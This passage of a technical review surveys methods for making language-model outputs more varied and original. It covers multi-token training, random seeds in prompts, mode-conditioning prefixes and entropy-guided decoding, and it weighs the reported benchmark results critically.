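Copying fell as creativity rose, except in the construction tasks, where the small multi-token models, particularly diffusion, copied slightly more than the next-token model. A model might also copy less simply because it has less capacity left for memorising. To rule this out, the researchers gave a multi-token model the random strings from its training data, and it reproduced the matching examples perfectly. The model had therefore memorised these examples, but it still wrote something new when given an unfamiliar string.

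### Less copying or more variety?

In almost all the settings, next-token models lost points mainly because they copied training examples, and less because their outputs were invalid or repeated. The fivefold gain is therefore mostly in originality rather than diversity.

Suppose a model only replayed random examples from the 50,000 in Gemma's sibling training set. In 1,024 draws, about 99% of its outputs would be distinct and all would be valid, but its creativity score would be zero.

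Nagarajan and colleagues checked this with GPT-2 on the sibling task by counting different valid outputs, whether or not they were copied. The next-token model scored higher on this count than the teacherless one at every stage of training. The next-token model's creativity score peaked after about 10,000 steps and then fell as copying increased, and the teacherless model overtook it on this score at about 20,000. When each model was measured at its own best point for creativity, the teacherless model was ahead on both measures. Its advantage in originality is therefore more robust than its advantage in variety, which depends on when training stops.

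An answer that appears in the training data is fine for someone who asks for a random city, but not for someone who wants a new puzzle.

The evidence from ordinary language is thin. The researchers trained several sizes of GPT-2 to summarise news articles, generated five summaries per article, and measured how many word sequences the summaries shared. On XSUM, a set of articles with one-sentence summaries, the larger teacherless models produced slightly more varied summaries than next-token models of the same quality, but the smaller ones did not. On a second set, from CNN and the Daily Mail, two of the four sizes showed a gain, but not the largest. The quality of the summaries improved more consistently than their variety. As the researchers acknowledge, summarisation is also a poor test of open-ended writing, because a summary has to follow the article.

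Models that reason before they answer may be able to avoid the problem by writing down a parent first, which would make the siblings easy to produce. Nagarajan and colleagues restrict their claims to supervised learning and did not test this, but they doubt that spelling out candidate plans is efficient when there are very many. Their argument applies most directly to text whose authors planned it but left no record of the plan, as most authors do.

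### Multi-token prediction in larger models

Many developers now use some form of multi-token prediction. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V3 and V4, Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models trained with it. A common version, described in the survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), adds several output heads to one shared network. Each head predicts a different future token from the same internal summary of the text so far.

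A large part of the appeal of multi-token training is faster generation. The extra heads draft several tokens at once and the full model checks them. This technique, called speculative decoding, doesn't change the distribution the answers come from, so it has no effect on diversity.

Teoh compared training methods on models with 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters. His own variant, Soft-MTP, trains the extra heads to match the model's later next-token predictions rather than the raw text, which removes much of the noise from their training signal. Before the programming tests, he discarded the extra heads and fine-tuned every model with the ordinary next-token loss. The table shows the results for the largest models.

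| Measure | Next-token | Standard multi-token | Soft-MTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on eight benchmarks | 56.8% | 56.8% | 57.3% |
| HumanEval problems solved within 16 attempts | 28.9% | 31.7% | 32.0% |
| HumanEval problems solved within 64 attempts | 39.0% | 40.9% | 43.9% |
| MBPP problems solved within 64 attempts | 58.8% | 59.8% | 61.0% |
| Speed of generation | 1× | 1.74× | 1.76× |

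The rows with many attempts come closest to testing diversity, since a model that tries different approaches is more likely to find one that works. But a model also does better on them if each attempt is more likely to be right, and Teoh did not count distinct solutions. More variety should normally help more as the number of attempts grows. On HumanEval, the lead of standard multi-token training over next-token training shrank from 2.8 points at 16 attempts to 1.8 points (three of 164 problems) at 64. Soft-MTP's lead grew from 3.1 to 4.9 points, so Soft-MTP is more likely to have increased variety.

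Accuracy doesn't always improve either. *KORMo* (2025), a report on a Korean open model, compared the two objectives in a small model under identical conditions, and the average score was 2 points lower with multi-token training.

The design of the extra heads also weakens any link to the sibling argument. *Multiple Token Divergence* (Herrmann, Alcaide et al., 2025) points out that developers commonly give the extra module the latest token as well. In the sibling task, a module that predicts the parent from the first child's position would then also receive the second child and could look up the parent from it, which is the kind of shortcut that teacherless training removes. The popularity of multi-token prediction in leading models is therefore weak evidence that they plan better, and no evidence that they give more varied answers.

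### Steering with the extra prediction

Herrmann and colleagues take the extra module's prediction as a sign of what is obvious at each step, because the module is much shallower than the full model. Their metric, Multiple Token Divergence, is the KL divergence between the module's prediction and the full model's. It is large where the full model's deeper computation changes the result. Their decoding method, Divergence Steering, moves the next-token distribution towards or away from the module's prediction.

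Let *p* be the full model's distribution and *m* the shallow module's, and let Θ be the angle whose cosine is Σ √(*p*ₖ*m*ₖ). The new probability of token *k* is

*s*ₖ = [ (sin((1 − α)Θ) × √*p*ₖ + sin(αΘ) × √*m*ₖ) / sin Θ ]²

When α is 0, the full model's distribution is unchanged, and when α is 1, the shallow prediction replaces it. A negative α moves the distribution away from the shallow prediction. For example, if the full model gives two words a probability of 0.5 each and the shallow module gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the first word rises to 0.66 at α = 0.5. At α = −0.5, it falls to 0.34, so the second word becomes more likely than the first.

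Herrmann and colleagues tried this on the four tasks with small transformers trained from scratch. In the sibling and triangle tasks, a positive α gave the best creativity scores, mainly because the models copied less. In the circle and line tasks, a negative α was better because more of the outputs were valid. For every task, the best combination of α and temperature beat the best temperature alone. However, a user would have to know in advance whether a task needs a positive or negative α, and can't tell from the task being "creative", since all four tasks use the same creativity measure.

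They also had MiMo-7B, an open model from Xiaomi, write stories at seven values of α and three temperatures, with 96 stories for each combination. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded them. The overall grade was highest at α = −0.1, and the stories seemed least predictable to the judge at −0.2. But the judge graded each story separately, so the grades don't measure how much the 96 stories in each combination differed from one another.

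### Diffusion and the order of writing

Diffusion models allow a more direct test of the objective, because they don't have to generate the first word first. Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained a small model of each kind on the same 50 million tokens of simple children's stories and generated 1,000 samples from each. The left-to-right model started 99.8% of its stories with the word "Once", and only 3.3% of its stories had a unique five-word opening, compared with 93.4% of the diffusion model's.

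The two models differ much less in the rest of the text. Self-BLEU, which measures shared word sequences, was 0.341 for the left-to-right model and 0.334 for the diffusion model. Many diffusion samples start in the middle of a scene, including one that begins "Mom asks." Since "Once upon a time" is the most common opening in the training stories, some of the variety in the diffusion model's openings is a failure to learn how the stories begin.

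The samplers differed too. Vicentino used top-p at 0.9 and a temperature of 0.8 for the left-to-right model, both of which reduce variety. The diffusion sampler started at a temperature of 1.2 and used a repetition penalty. With one run of each model and 32% more parameters in the diffusion model, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the training objective.

Freedom of order can even reduce coverage on reasoning problems. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) compares diffusion models decoding in any order with the same kind of decoding restricted to left to right. The two did about equally well with a single attempt. With 1,024 attempts, the free order solved fewer problems, nearly all of which the left-to-right order also solved. The paper's explanation is that a free order lets the model put off the uncertain positions, where different solutions would diverge.

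*Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* (2026) attributes the loss to the sampler instead. The usual sampler proposes tokens, keeps those with a high probability and masks the rest again, so unusual tokens are rarely kept. The paper tests another rule that also postpones uncertain positions but doesn't reject unlikely tokens in this way. With 64 attempts per problem, this rule's coverage was about the same as that of left-to-right decoding. Postponing uncertain positions therefore can't be the main cause of the loss, and diffusion models may seem to lack variety because the usual sampler discards unlikely tokens.

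## Random seeds in the input instead of randomness at the output

Multi-token training is meant to teach a model, from examples alone, to make a random choice before it writes, such as picking the parent first in the sibling task. Nagarajan and colleagues also tried putting the randomness into the input, a method they call seed-conditioning.

Each training example began with a seed, a random string unrelated to the rest of the example. The seed was ten capital letters by default. At test time, the model received a new seed for each output.

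Greedy decoding shows the effect of the seeds most clearly because it always gives the same answer to the same input, so any variety must come from the seeds. With new seeds, it produced varied outputs and respectable creativity scores (the share of outputs that are valid, new and not repeated).

Longer seeds raised the score further. A shortage of seeds can't explain this, since there are about 457,000 possible four-letter seeds and a test needs only about a thousand.

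Nagarajan and colleagues also tried an empty prefix and a prefix of pause tokens, which are fixed, meaningless tokens that give a model more steps of computation before it answers. With Gemma, both had creativity scores close to zero, even with temperature sampling. Many outputs were still valid, which suggests that the models kept returning to the same original answer. Extra computation alone therefore doesn't explain the benefit of seeds. With the smaller GPT-2 model at its default settings, adding a seed improved the score at any given temperature.

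In a breakdown of GPT-2's results on the sibling task, seeds increased diversity but did little to reduce copying from the training data. Seeds therefore address repetition more directly than multi-token training, which most clearly improved originality.

### Why an arbitrary string might help

Part of the advantage of seeds over temperature sampling comes from top-k. The GPT-2 experiments kept only the 50 most probable tokens by default, and the default family graph has 2,500 children. If each child is one token, a model with a fixed input can start its answer with only 50 of them at any temperature, but a new seed can change which 50. Without top-k, seeds gave GPT-2 no advantage on the sibling and triangle tasks. However, top-k doesn't explain the gains for Gemma, which ran without it, or on the circle and line tasks, which use fewer than 50 tokens.

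Nagarajan and colleagues offer two speculative explanations for why seeds help. A seed may let the model commit to one plan and work out only that plan's tokens. Without a seed, the model has to track many plans at once and compute a distribution over all their tokens at every step. A seed may also help the model coordinate several choices in advance, such as the order of the nine links in a circle, instead of settling them one by one.

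They say they don't understand why the method works. Older generative models, such as generative adversarial networks, also turn random input into varied output, but their training only requires the outputs as a whole to resemble the data. Seed-conditioning pairs each seed with one arbitrary example, so one might expect the model to memorise the pairs and produce nonsense for a new seed.

Raghunathan's description of seeds as working "as well, if not better" than temperature sampling is fair for these artificial tasks, but there is no evidence yet that this carries over to realistic text. On news summaries, seeds did not change the diversity of GPT-2's outputs, though a summary leaves little room for variety. Seeds also did not help the diffusion model on the sibling task.

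### A string the model writes itself

Seed-conditioning needs a specially trained model, so most chatbot users can't use it. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) replaces the training with an instruction telling the model to write a random string, work out a choice from it, and then answer.

For example, suppose the options are rock (0), paper (1) and scissors (2), and the model writes "k7Qz". Each character has a standard numerical code, here 107, 55, 81 and 122. The codes add up to 365, and dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 2, so the answer is scissors. If the last letter had been "y" (121), the sum would have been 364 and the answer paper. To choose rock, paper and scissors with probabilities of 10%, 20% and 70%, the model can divide by 10 instead. A remainder of 0 then means rock, 1 or 2 means paper, and 3 to 9 means scissors.

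The randomness still comes from the sampler, which draws the characters of the string. At temperature zero, the same prompt would give the same string and the same move. The draw now takes place when the model writes the string instead of when it chooses the move. The model may give "rock" a much higher probability than the other moves, but it probably spreads probability more evenly across strings.

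Adding up the codes also removes much of the remaining bias. Suppose the choice is heads or tails, and each character independently has a 60% chance of an odd code. One character gives an even number 40% of the time, but the sum of two is even 52% of the time, and the sum of four 50.08%. Misaki and Akiba prove a general bound for *n* independent characters and *M* options, where *M* is a prime number:

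distance from uniform ≤ (√(*M* − 1) / 2) × 2*d*₁ × 2*d*₂ × … × 2*d*ₙ

The distance is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. *d*ᵢ is this distance for the remainder of character *i*. Every character with a *d*ᵢ below one half tightens the bound. In the coin example, *d*ᵢ is 0.1, so the bound for four characters is 0.0008, which is exactly the remaining bias.

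Characters written by a language model depend on one another, so the proof doesn't strictly apply. But in 5,000 strings from DeepSeek-R1, the remainders of nearby characters were close to independent. A second theorem covers dependent characters if the model applies a randomly chosen hash function, a more elaborate formula for turning a string into a number.

#### Hitting a target distribution

Misaki and Akiba gave five models a list of options with their probabilities and had each model choose 100 times, repeating every test ten times. The table shows the average total variation distance in percentage points, which is the share of choices that would have to change to match the target. In the coin test, tails has a probability of 70%. In the other test, one of nine options has a probability of 36% and the rest have 8% each.

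| Model | Coin, plain prompt | Coin, with string | Nine options, plain prompt | Nine options, with string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.7 | 6.2 | 63.8 | 24.5 |
| GPT-4o | 30.0 | 10.8 | 63.3 | 22.2 |
| o4-mini-high | 28.0 | 13.1 | 23.0 | 14.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 29.6 | 4.5 | 60.9 | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.2 | 4.3 | 45.8 | 13.7 |

With the plain prompt, GPT-4o's distance for the coin was 30.0 in all ten repeats, so it must have answered "tails" every time. An ordinary random number generator scored 4.0 on the coin and 12.8 on the nine options, because 100 draws rarely match a target exactly. With the string, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the generator.

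The string didn't help QwQ-32B with a fair coin, where the distance rose from 5.0 to 6.6. Misaki and Akiba examined 1,000 of its replies to this task and found that 947 of the strings began with "7". In 50 replies the model used only the first character of the string. That character was "7" in 45 of them, and 43 of those 45 came out as tails. This flaw affects too few replies to matter much, and the change from 5.0 to 6.6 is well within the variation between repeats.

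The method also depends on correct arithmetic. For DeepSeek-R1 on the nine options, the distance fell from 44.6 with eight-character strings to 14.1 with strings of about 24 characters, then rose to 26.4 at about 140. In theory, longer strings should never hurt, so Misaki and Akiba attribute the rise to mistakes in the longer calculations. Qwen3-1.7B had similar trouble, and the string made it much worse at simulating a fair coin, although it helped small models with stronger reasoning training.

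The model also played rock paper scissors against ten strong programs that could see every earlier move, though the model itself could not. It lost on average with a plain prompt, but with the string its average score was close to zero, the expected score for perfectly random play.

#### Open-ended questions

For open-ended questions, the instruction is to use the string to produce one diverse answer. Misaki and Akiba collected eight answers from DeepSeek-R1 to each of the 100 hand-written prompts in NoveltyBench. Utility, the second score below, also depends on the quality of each distinct answer.

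| Method | Distinct answers out of 8 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a different answer each time | 4.70 | 5.17 |
| Temperature raised from 0.6 to 1.0 | 5.57 | 6.03 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 5.63 | 5.57 |
| Calls to a random-number tool | 5.72 | 5.33 |
| Random string supplied in the prompt | 6.00 | 5.76 |
| String Seed of Thought | 6.19 | 5.92 |
| String Seed of Thought, shorter instruction | 6.26 | 5.72 |

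The string gave the most distinct answers, but the higher temperature had slightly better utility and needs no extra text. On 1,000 prompts from real users, the string raised the number of distinct answers from 3.39 to 5.25, but this test compared it only with the plain request. Seed prompting trailed other methods in a 2026 comparison.

Misaki and Akiba argue that a model does better with its own string than with one from outside, because it can write a string that is easy for it to use. The evidence is thin, since the utility gap between their method and the supplied string is 0.16, smaller than the 0.20 gap between two wordings of their instruction. Most of the benefit seems to come from telling the model to base its answer on a random string, whatever the source.

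An analysis of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning shows that it most often listed candidate answers and used the string to pick one, so the result could be only as varied as the list. For creative prompts, it more often built a template, such as a story outline, and used different parts of the string to fill in the details. This allows many more combinations than picking one answer from a list.

### Random words and a random first token

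Random text can have some effect even if the model isn't told to use it. Agrawal and Goyal (2026), in *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, put an unrelated word or sentence in front of requests such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors". They collected 100 lists for each of 100 such requests, at a temperature of 0.9. The table shows the median number of different items across the 100 lists.

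| Model | No added text | One random word | One random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 35 | 31 |
| Mistral Large | 21 | 26 | 28 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 31 | 33 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16 | 18 | 17 |

The gains are statistically significant but mostly small, as Agrawal and Goyal acknowledge. Claude's entropy rose from 3.65 to 3.69 bits, or from 12.6 to 12.9 effective items. Since each list contains ten items, the minimum is 10, so Claude was still giving nearly the same list every time. The random words have no apparent effect in one of the paper's examples, where "curl clone complication giggle dangerous" comes before a request for indigenous languages and the list begins with Navajo, Cherokee and Lakota.

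Using two, five or ten random words brought no clear improvement over one. Agrawal and Goyal also report that random letters worked for Gemma, but their figures for letters are all identical to those for words, which may be a copying error. They did not measure the accuracy of the lists, though they noticed no irrelevant answers.

A random start has a stronger effect when there is no request to answer. *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a broad sample of a model's own text to protect its existing skills while editing facts stored in its weights. When generation began from only the standard start-of-text marker, post-trained models kept producing chat openings such as "Certainly!" and "Sure!". Starting from one token drawn at random from the whole vocabulary stopped this and produced a mix of prose, code and mathematics.

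Kwon and colleagues suggest that one odd token is enough to make the model depart from its usual opening, after which it soon returns to coherent text. Several random tokens in a row form a sequence that the model has probably never seen, and the nonsense stays in its context. In tests on OLMo 2, the average score for skills that survived editing was 0.544 with the marker alone, 0.607 with one random token and 0.565 with four. This score measures diversity only indirectly, and the ranking changed with the number of edits. One random token did best after 2,000 and 5,000 edits but worst after 1,000.

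Still, in both studies, extra random text did little or nothing for models that had not been trained with seeds, whereas longer seeds helped the models that Nagarajan and colleagues had trained with them.

### Prefixes with a meaning

A random seed changes the answer unpredictably. In *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025) instead use prefixes that stand for particular approaches to a problem, which they call modes. They put a label for the approach in front of each training solution and fine-tune the model on the labeled solutions. At test time, they divide the attempts equally among the labels. In another version, they train a separate model for each approach.

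They measure success by pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, this is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With two approaches that succeed with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and half of the attempts for each, it becomes

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)^(*k*/2) × (1 − *p*₂)^(*k*/2)

Suppose one approach solves a problem in 20% of attempts and the other never does. A model that picks between them with equal probability has a 65% chance of solving the problem within ten attempts. Making five attempts with each approach raises this only to 67%. The gain is much larger when the model strongly prefers the wrong approach. If it picks the useful one only 5% of the time, its chance is about 10%, and splitting the ten attempts equally raises it to 67%.

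But an equal split also discards any useful preference the model has. If the model picked the approach that works 95% of the time, its chance of success would be 88%, and the split would lower that to 67%. Wu and colleagues prove that the equal split is better on average if the model's preference is centred on one half, so that it doesn't systematically favour the approach that works.

#### Number puzzles and mathematics

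The first test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The training solutions used either depth-first search, which follows one line of calculation to its end before trying another, or breadth-first search, which develops many partial calculations side by side. After ordinary training, Qwen2.5 models used mostly one method on many of the puzzles, even when the training data was split evenly between the two.

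Using a separate model for each method raised pass@1024 by up to 8% on ordinary puzzles and by up to 20% on puzzles chosen because one of the two methods almost always fails on them. A single model with prefixes also outperformed ordinary training for most model sizes.

As a control, Wu and colleagues divided the training data into two groups at random. This sometimes helped too, but never more than dividing it by search method. An arbitrary division may therefore provide some of the benefit, as it does in seed-conditioning, but meaningful groups are the safer choice.

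For mathematics, the two modes were two teacher models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Fine-tuning on a plain mixture of their solutions did no better than using the better teacher alone. Adding a prefix that named the teacher to the same data improved pass@k on the 500 problems of MATH500 by up to 10% for the smallest Qwen model and 15% for OLMo 2 7B. Prefixes generally did better here than training a separate model for each teacher, probably because both styles of solution rely on the same mathematical knowledge.

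In long-reasoning tests on AIME 2025, a harder mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with mode-conditioning solved as many problems in 256 attempts as the ordinary version did in 1,024. The competition has only 30 problems, so one or two can noticeably shift the curve. As with Teoh's multi-token models, a better score over many attempts doesn't prove that the solutions are more varied.

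Most training data don't label the approach each solution takes. Wu and colleagues therefore grouped solutions automatically by the similarity of their gradients. A solution's gradient is the direction to move the model's weights to make that solution more probable. On the data from two teachers, the groups matched the teachers with an F1 score of 98.7%. On NuminaMath, a general collection of mathematics problems whose approaches were not known in advance, conditioning on groups found this way improved pass@k by up to 10%.

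The advantage also remained after reinforcement learning. Accuracy on a single attempt was the same as with ordinary fine-tuning, but mode-conditioning was already ahead at two attempts. This test used a separate model for each mode, so the two attempts came from different models. Any two separately trained models make somewhat different mistakes, so a random division of the data would have been a useful control here as well.

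Most of these experiments use two modes, which is enough to stop a model from repeating one failed strategy but too few to cover a question with hundreds of good answers. *Forty Shades of Blue* proposes a method between seeds and labelled modes. It adds numbered tokens that initially have no meaning, and uses reinforcement learning to reward both quality and diversity so that the model learns to give a different kind of good answer for each number.

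## Decoding that seeks entropy

Another group of methods uses entropy or a related signal to guide how the decoder picks tokens, instead of changing the model's input as seeds and prefixes do.

Making every step as random as possible doesn't spread the outputs evenly over the answers. Suppose a question has nine admissible answers, one starting with token A and eight with token B. Maximising entropy at the first step gives A and B a probability of one half each. Half of all outputs then contain A's only answer, while each of B's answers appears in one output in 16. An even spread would give A's answer one ninth of the outputs.

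The even spread has a *lower* entropy at the first step, 0.35 compared with 0.69. (These values are in nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms.) Over whole answers it does better, with an effective number of 9 instead of 5.7. The chain rule for entropy explains the difference:

entropy of whole answers = entropy of the first step + Σ p(*a*) × F(*a*)

F(*a*), the future entropy of token *a*, is the entropy of everything that can follow it. Total entropy is largest when each token's probability is proportional to exp(F(*a*)), which is 1 for A and 8 for B. A decoder that uses only the current next-token distribution can't find this solution because it has no access to F.

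A weakness of future entropy is that it counts bad continuations as well as good ones. If B led to eight kinds of gibberish, the same rule would put eight ninths of the probability on gibberish. Someone who only wants a list of all nine answers could follow every branch and ignore the probabilities.

### Token temperature and sequence temperature

Ordinary temperature also adjusts each step without accounting for how many answers can follow from each choice. Suppose a model chooses between A and B with probability 0.5 each, where A leads to one answer and B leads to eight equally likely answers. The distribution at each step is already uniform, so changing the temperature has no effect, and A's answer keeps its 50% probability.

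Sequence temperature instead raises the probability of each *whole answer* to the power 1/*T* and rescales. At *T* = 2, A's share falls to 26%, and it approaches one ninth as *T* grows. Token by token, the rule is

new probability of token *a* ∝ p(*a*)^(1/*T*) × Σ p(rest | *a*)^(1/*T*)

where the sum covers every possible way to finish the answer. In the example, the sum is 1 for A and 2.8 for B. Ordinary temperature sampling leaves this factor out, since a real text has far too many possible endings to add up.

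Sima, Papagiannis and colleagues, in *Temperature Sampling is Entropy-Optimal*, prove a result that seems to contradict this. They show that ordinary temperature sampling, with one fixed temperature, maximises the sum of the per-step entropies, subject to a limit on how improbable the text may be. But because a token's effect on later steps is hard to predict, they assume that the later distributions don't depend on which token the sampler picks. That assumption fails in the example, where choosing A leaves no further choice and choosing B leaves eight options. Their theorem shows that temperature sampling is the best rule for a decoder that ignores how its tokens affect later steps.

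### Matching the entropy of real text

The highest possible entropy is a poor target for ordinary prose. In *The Stable Entropy Hypothesis and Entropy-Aware Decoding*, Arora, O'Donnell and colleagues (2023) measured GPT-2 XL's next-token entropy along Wikipedia passages. After they smoothed it over neighbouring tokens, the entropy stayed in a nearly flat band about 2 nats wide. Entropy under greedy decoding and beam search fell far below this band. Across decoding settings, text whose entropy was outside the band more often scored worse on an automatic measure of quality (a correlation of −0.92). Entropy below the band was associated with repetition, and entropy above it with incoherence.

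EPIC combines this idea with future entropy. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, reweight each token by

new probability of token *a* ∝ p(*a*) × exp(−α × Fₖ(*a*))

Here Fₖ is the entropy of the next *k* tokens after *a*, and *k* is 4 in the experiments. A negative α favours tokens with varied continuations, and a positive α favours tokens with predictable ones. In the example, if the lookahead reached the end of every answer, α = −1 would give A its one-ninth share, while α = 0.2 would raise A from 50% to 60%.

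Ahmed and Singh choose α to match the entropy of a reference text rather than to maximise entropy. They take held-out text, or text that a larger model wrote for the same task, and find the α at which the reweighted model's choices have the same average lookahead entropy as the text's tokens. Raising α never raises the model's average, so a simple search finds the value. They prove that this α also maximises the probability of the reference text under this kind of reweighting. Since α = 0 leaves the model unchanged, the reweighted model fits the reference text at least as well as the original does.

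EPIC therefore aligns a model's entropy with that of a reference. If the model's outputs are more varied than the reference, EPIC makes them less varied. This is useful for matching the variety of human writing, but not for making every answer equally likely.

The correction is also fairly small, and its lookahead is short. The largest α found in any domain was 0.2, which changes the odds between two tokens by a factor of 1.22 for each nat of difference in lookahead entropy. If B's eight answers shared their next four tokens and diverged only later, F₄ would be zero for both A and B, and A would keep its 50%.

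Ahmed and Singh describe EPIC as suppressing both repetitive continuations and gibberish. With a single fixed α, the formula can't do both, because exp(−αF) either always rises or always falls as F increases. The formula moves the average entropy to the right level but doesn't keep each text's entropy within a band.

### Avoiding a lookahead for every token

Computing Fₖ for every token in the vocabulary would take at least one extra run of the model per token, often more than 100,000 runs at every step. Ahmed and Singh avoid this with the Gumbel-Max trick, which samples a token by adding an independent random number to each token's log-probability and picking the token with the highest total. If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, each token is picked with exactly its own probability.

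EPIC subtracts α × Fₖ from each token's total, then picks the token with the highest result. Bounds on the entropy rule out most tokens without a lookahead. For example, if α is 0.2 and every lookahead entropy must be between 0 and 5 nats, the subtraction can change the gap between two tokens by at most 1, so a token whose total is more than 1 below the highest can't be picked. On average, fewer than three tokens remain, whatever the vocabulary size. The program computes lookaheads for these tokens, most promising first, and stops when none of the others can overtake the best so far. Ahmed and Singh expect to need about four lookaheads per step under their own bounds.

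They call the sampling exact, which is true only if the bounds hold for every token and the entropies are correct. In practice, they estimate each entropy from two to four sampled continuations. To reduce noise, they add up the entropies of the full next-token distributions along each continuation, instead of using the probabilities of the sampled tokens.

### Stories, summaries and school maths

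For stories and news summaries, a judge model compared each method's outputs with those of min-p.

| Method | Stories: win rate | Stories: Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Summaries: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 58% | 1.55 | 56% |
| Top-k, *k* = 50 | 54% | 1.84 | 49% |
| Top-p, *p* = 0.9 | 51% | 1.92 | 52% |
| Typical sampling | 43% | 1.80 | 49% |
| Temperature 1.5, no truncation | 0% | 0.69 | 2% |
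| Min-p | – | 2.12 | – |

Typical sampling keeps the tokens whose improbability is close to the average for that step. EPIC's stories have the best win rate and share fewer word sequences with one another than those of any other method except high temperature, which mostly produced gibberish. Their Self-BLEU is about the same as that of human-written stories, as it should be for a method that matches entropy. But Self-BLEU measures wording, and Ahmed and Singh didn't test whether the plots were more varied.

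The win rates are averages over ten rounds of judging, but every round used the same generated stories. Averaging reduces noise from the judge but doesn't show whether a new batch of stories would do as well.

On GSM8K, EPIC was right 85.4% of the time, compared with 79.3% for greedy decoding and 75.6% for the better of two min-p settings. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 82 problems, of which EPIC would have solved 70 and greedy decoding 65. A gap of five problems is too small to establish a difference. Greedy decoding also beat every sampler except EPIC, so if EPIC does help with maths, it probably doesn't do so by adding variety.

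### Branching where the model is uncertain

Other methods use the entropy at the current step to decide where to try several tokens. Their main results measure accuracy, not diversity.

*Entropy-Tree* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) grows a tree of solutions to one problem. It samples normally until the next-token entropy exceeds a threshold, set at the 80th percentile, and then starts a branch with each of the few most probable tokens. It keeps branching wherever entropy exceeds the threshold until the tree has 20 leaves. Each branch then continues by ordinary sampling, so two branches can reach the same solution.

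With Qwen2.5-7B, at least one of the tree's 20 leaves was correct on 83.4% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 80.6% for 20 independent samples. About 13 leaves did as well as the 20 samples. Across three model sizes and seven datasets, the tree did better in 15 of 21 comparisons, tied in four and did worse in two. The gains are mostly small, and the largest, on AIME 2025, is four problems out of 30.

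EDEN (Evans, Ganesh and Ardon, 2026, *Entropy-informed Decoding*) also branches more where entropy is high, but its purpose is nearly the opposite. It is meant to find the single most probable answer with less computation than beam search. At each step, it tries a number of tokens proportional to the entropy, from one to five in the main tests. It keeps the best partial answers and returns one complete answer at the end.

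With Llama 3.2 3B, EDEN solved 31.3% of HumanEval's programming problems using 965 expansions (extensions of a partial answer), while beam search of width three solved 28.8% using 1,200. On GSM8K, EDEN was slightly less accurate than beam search (80.5% versus 81.5%) but used half as many expansions. These differences in accuracy are smaller than the margins of error, so the reduction in expansions is the firmer result.

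EDEN's search does not increase output diversity. In the example with nine answers, A's answer is the most probable at 0.5, so a perfect search would return it every time. Trying more branches improves coverage only if the decoder also keeps the answers it finds on them.

### Signals from inside the model

Ordinary decoding uses only the output of a transformer's last layer. *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes Exploratory Sampling, which also uses the first layer to estimate how familiar a passage is. While the model generates several answers in parallel, a small network learns to predict the last layer's hidden vector from the first layer's. Its predictions improve on patterns that have already appeared in the answers, so a large error suggests that a passage contains something new.

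The decoder converts the small network's prediction into a token distribution *d* and samples from

new probability of token *a* ∝ p(*a*)^(1 + β) / *d*(*a*)^β

with β = 0.25. If the model gives two words a probability of 0.5 each and the small network predicts 0.8 and 0.2, the new probabilities are 0.41 and 0.59. This is close to Divergence Steering with a negative α. The difference is that the prediction here depends on what the other answers in the batch have already done, so the method is meant to push them apart. A user who asks for a single answer would get little of this benefit.

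Exploratory Sampling is the only one of these methods whose developers measured both accuracy and diversity of meaning. They generated 16 outputs per prompt with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Method | Stories: Vendi score | Stories: cosine similarity | AIME 2025: solved within 16 attempts | AIME 2025: Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1.62 | 0.58 | 30.3% | 0.32 |
| Min-p | 1.56 | 0.62 | 29.5% | 0.30 |
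| OverRIDE | 1.61 | 0.59 | 27.7% | 0.35 |
| Exploratory Sampling | 1.67 | 0.57 | 31.7% | 0.46 |

OverRIDE also learns during generation, but it penalises repeated tokens instead of familiar hidden vectors. The gain on stories is tiny, and by this measure 16 continuations still amount to fewer than two distinct ones. The gain on maths looks larger, but those figures are below 1, which a Vendi score can't be as Friedman and Dieng define it, so they must be on another scale. If they are logarithms, the effective number of distinct outputs rose from about 1.4 to 1.6.

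The method was most effective with GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, for which eight attempts did about as well as 64 with the other decoders. Its performance also depends on β. Qwen solved 46.7% of AIME 2025 problems within 64 attempts at β = 0.25 and 30.0% at β = 0.5.

Zeng and colleagues also report that stories generated with their method were more predictable under another model than stories from plain sampling, and they count this as better quality. Part of the increase in predictability may come from the exponent 1 + β, because where *d* is flat, the formula is equivalent to lowering the temperature to 0.8.

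Latent Exploration Decoding tries to recover lost variety from a model's later layers. Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues (2026) found in *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* that raising the temperature no longer helps several recent reasoning models solve more problems over many attempts. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the most probable token typically has more than 90% of the final probability. Converting the hidden vectors of layers before the last into token distributions gives much flatter distributions.

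Their rule works as follows:

1. Take the token distributions from the last several layers, and keep only the tokens that the final layer ranks highest.
2. Add the distributions together, starting from the final layer and moving back one layer at a time.
3. Sample from whichever of these running totals has the highest entropy after rescaling.

The decoder uses this mixture mainly where the final layer's prediction is uncertain, and only while the model is reasoning. The share of problems solved within 16 attempts rose from 88.8% to 89.7%, averaged across three models and six benchmarks. Tan and colleagues didn't measure how different the solutions were.

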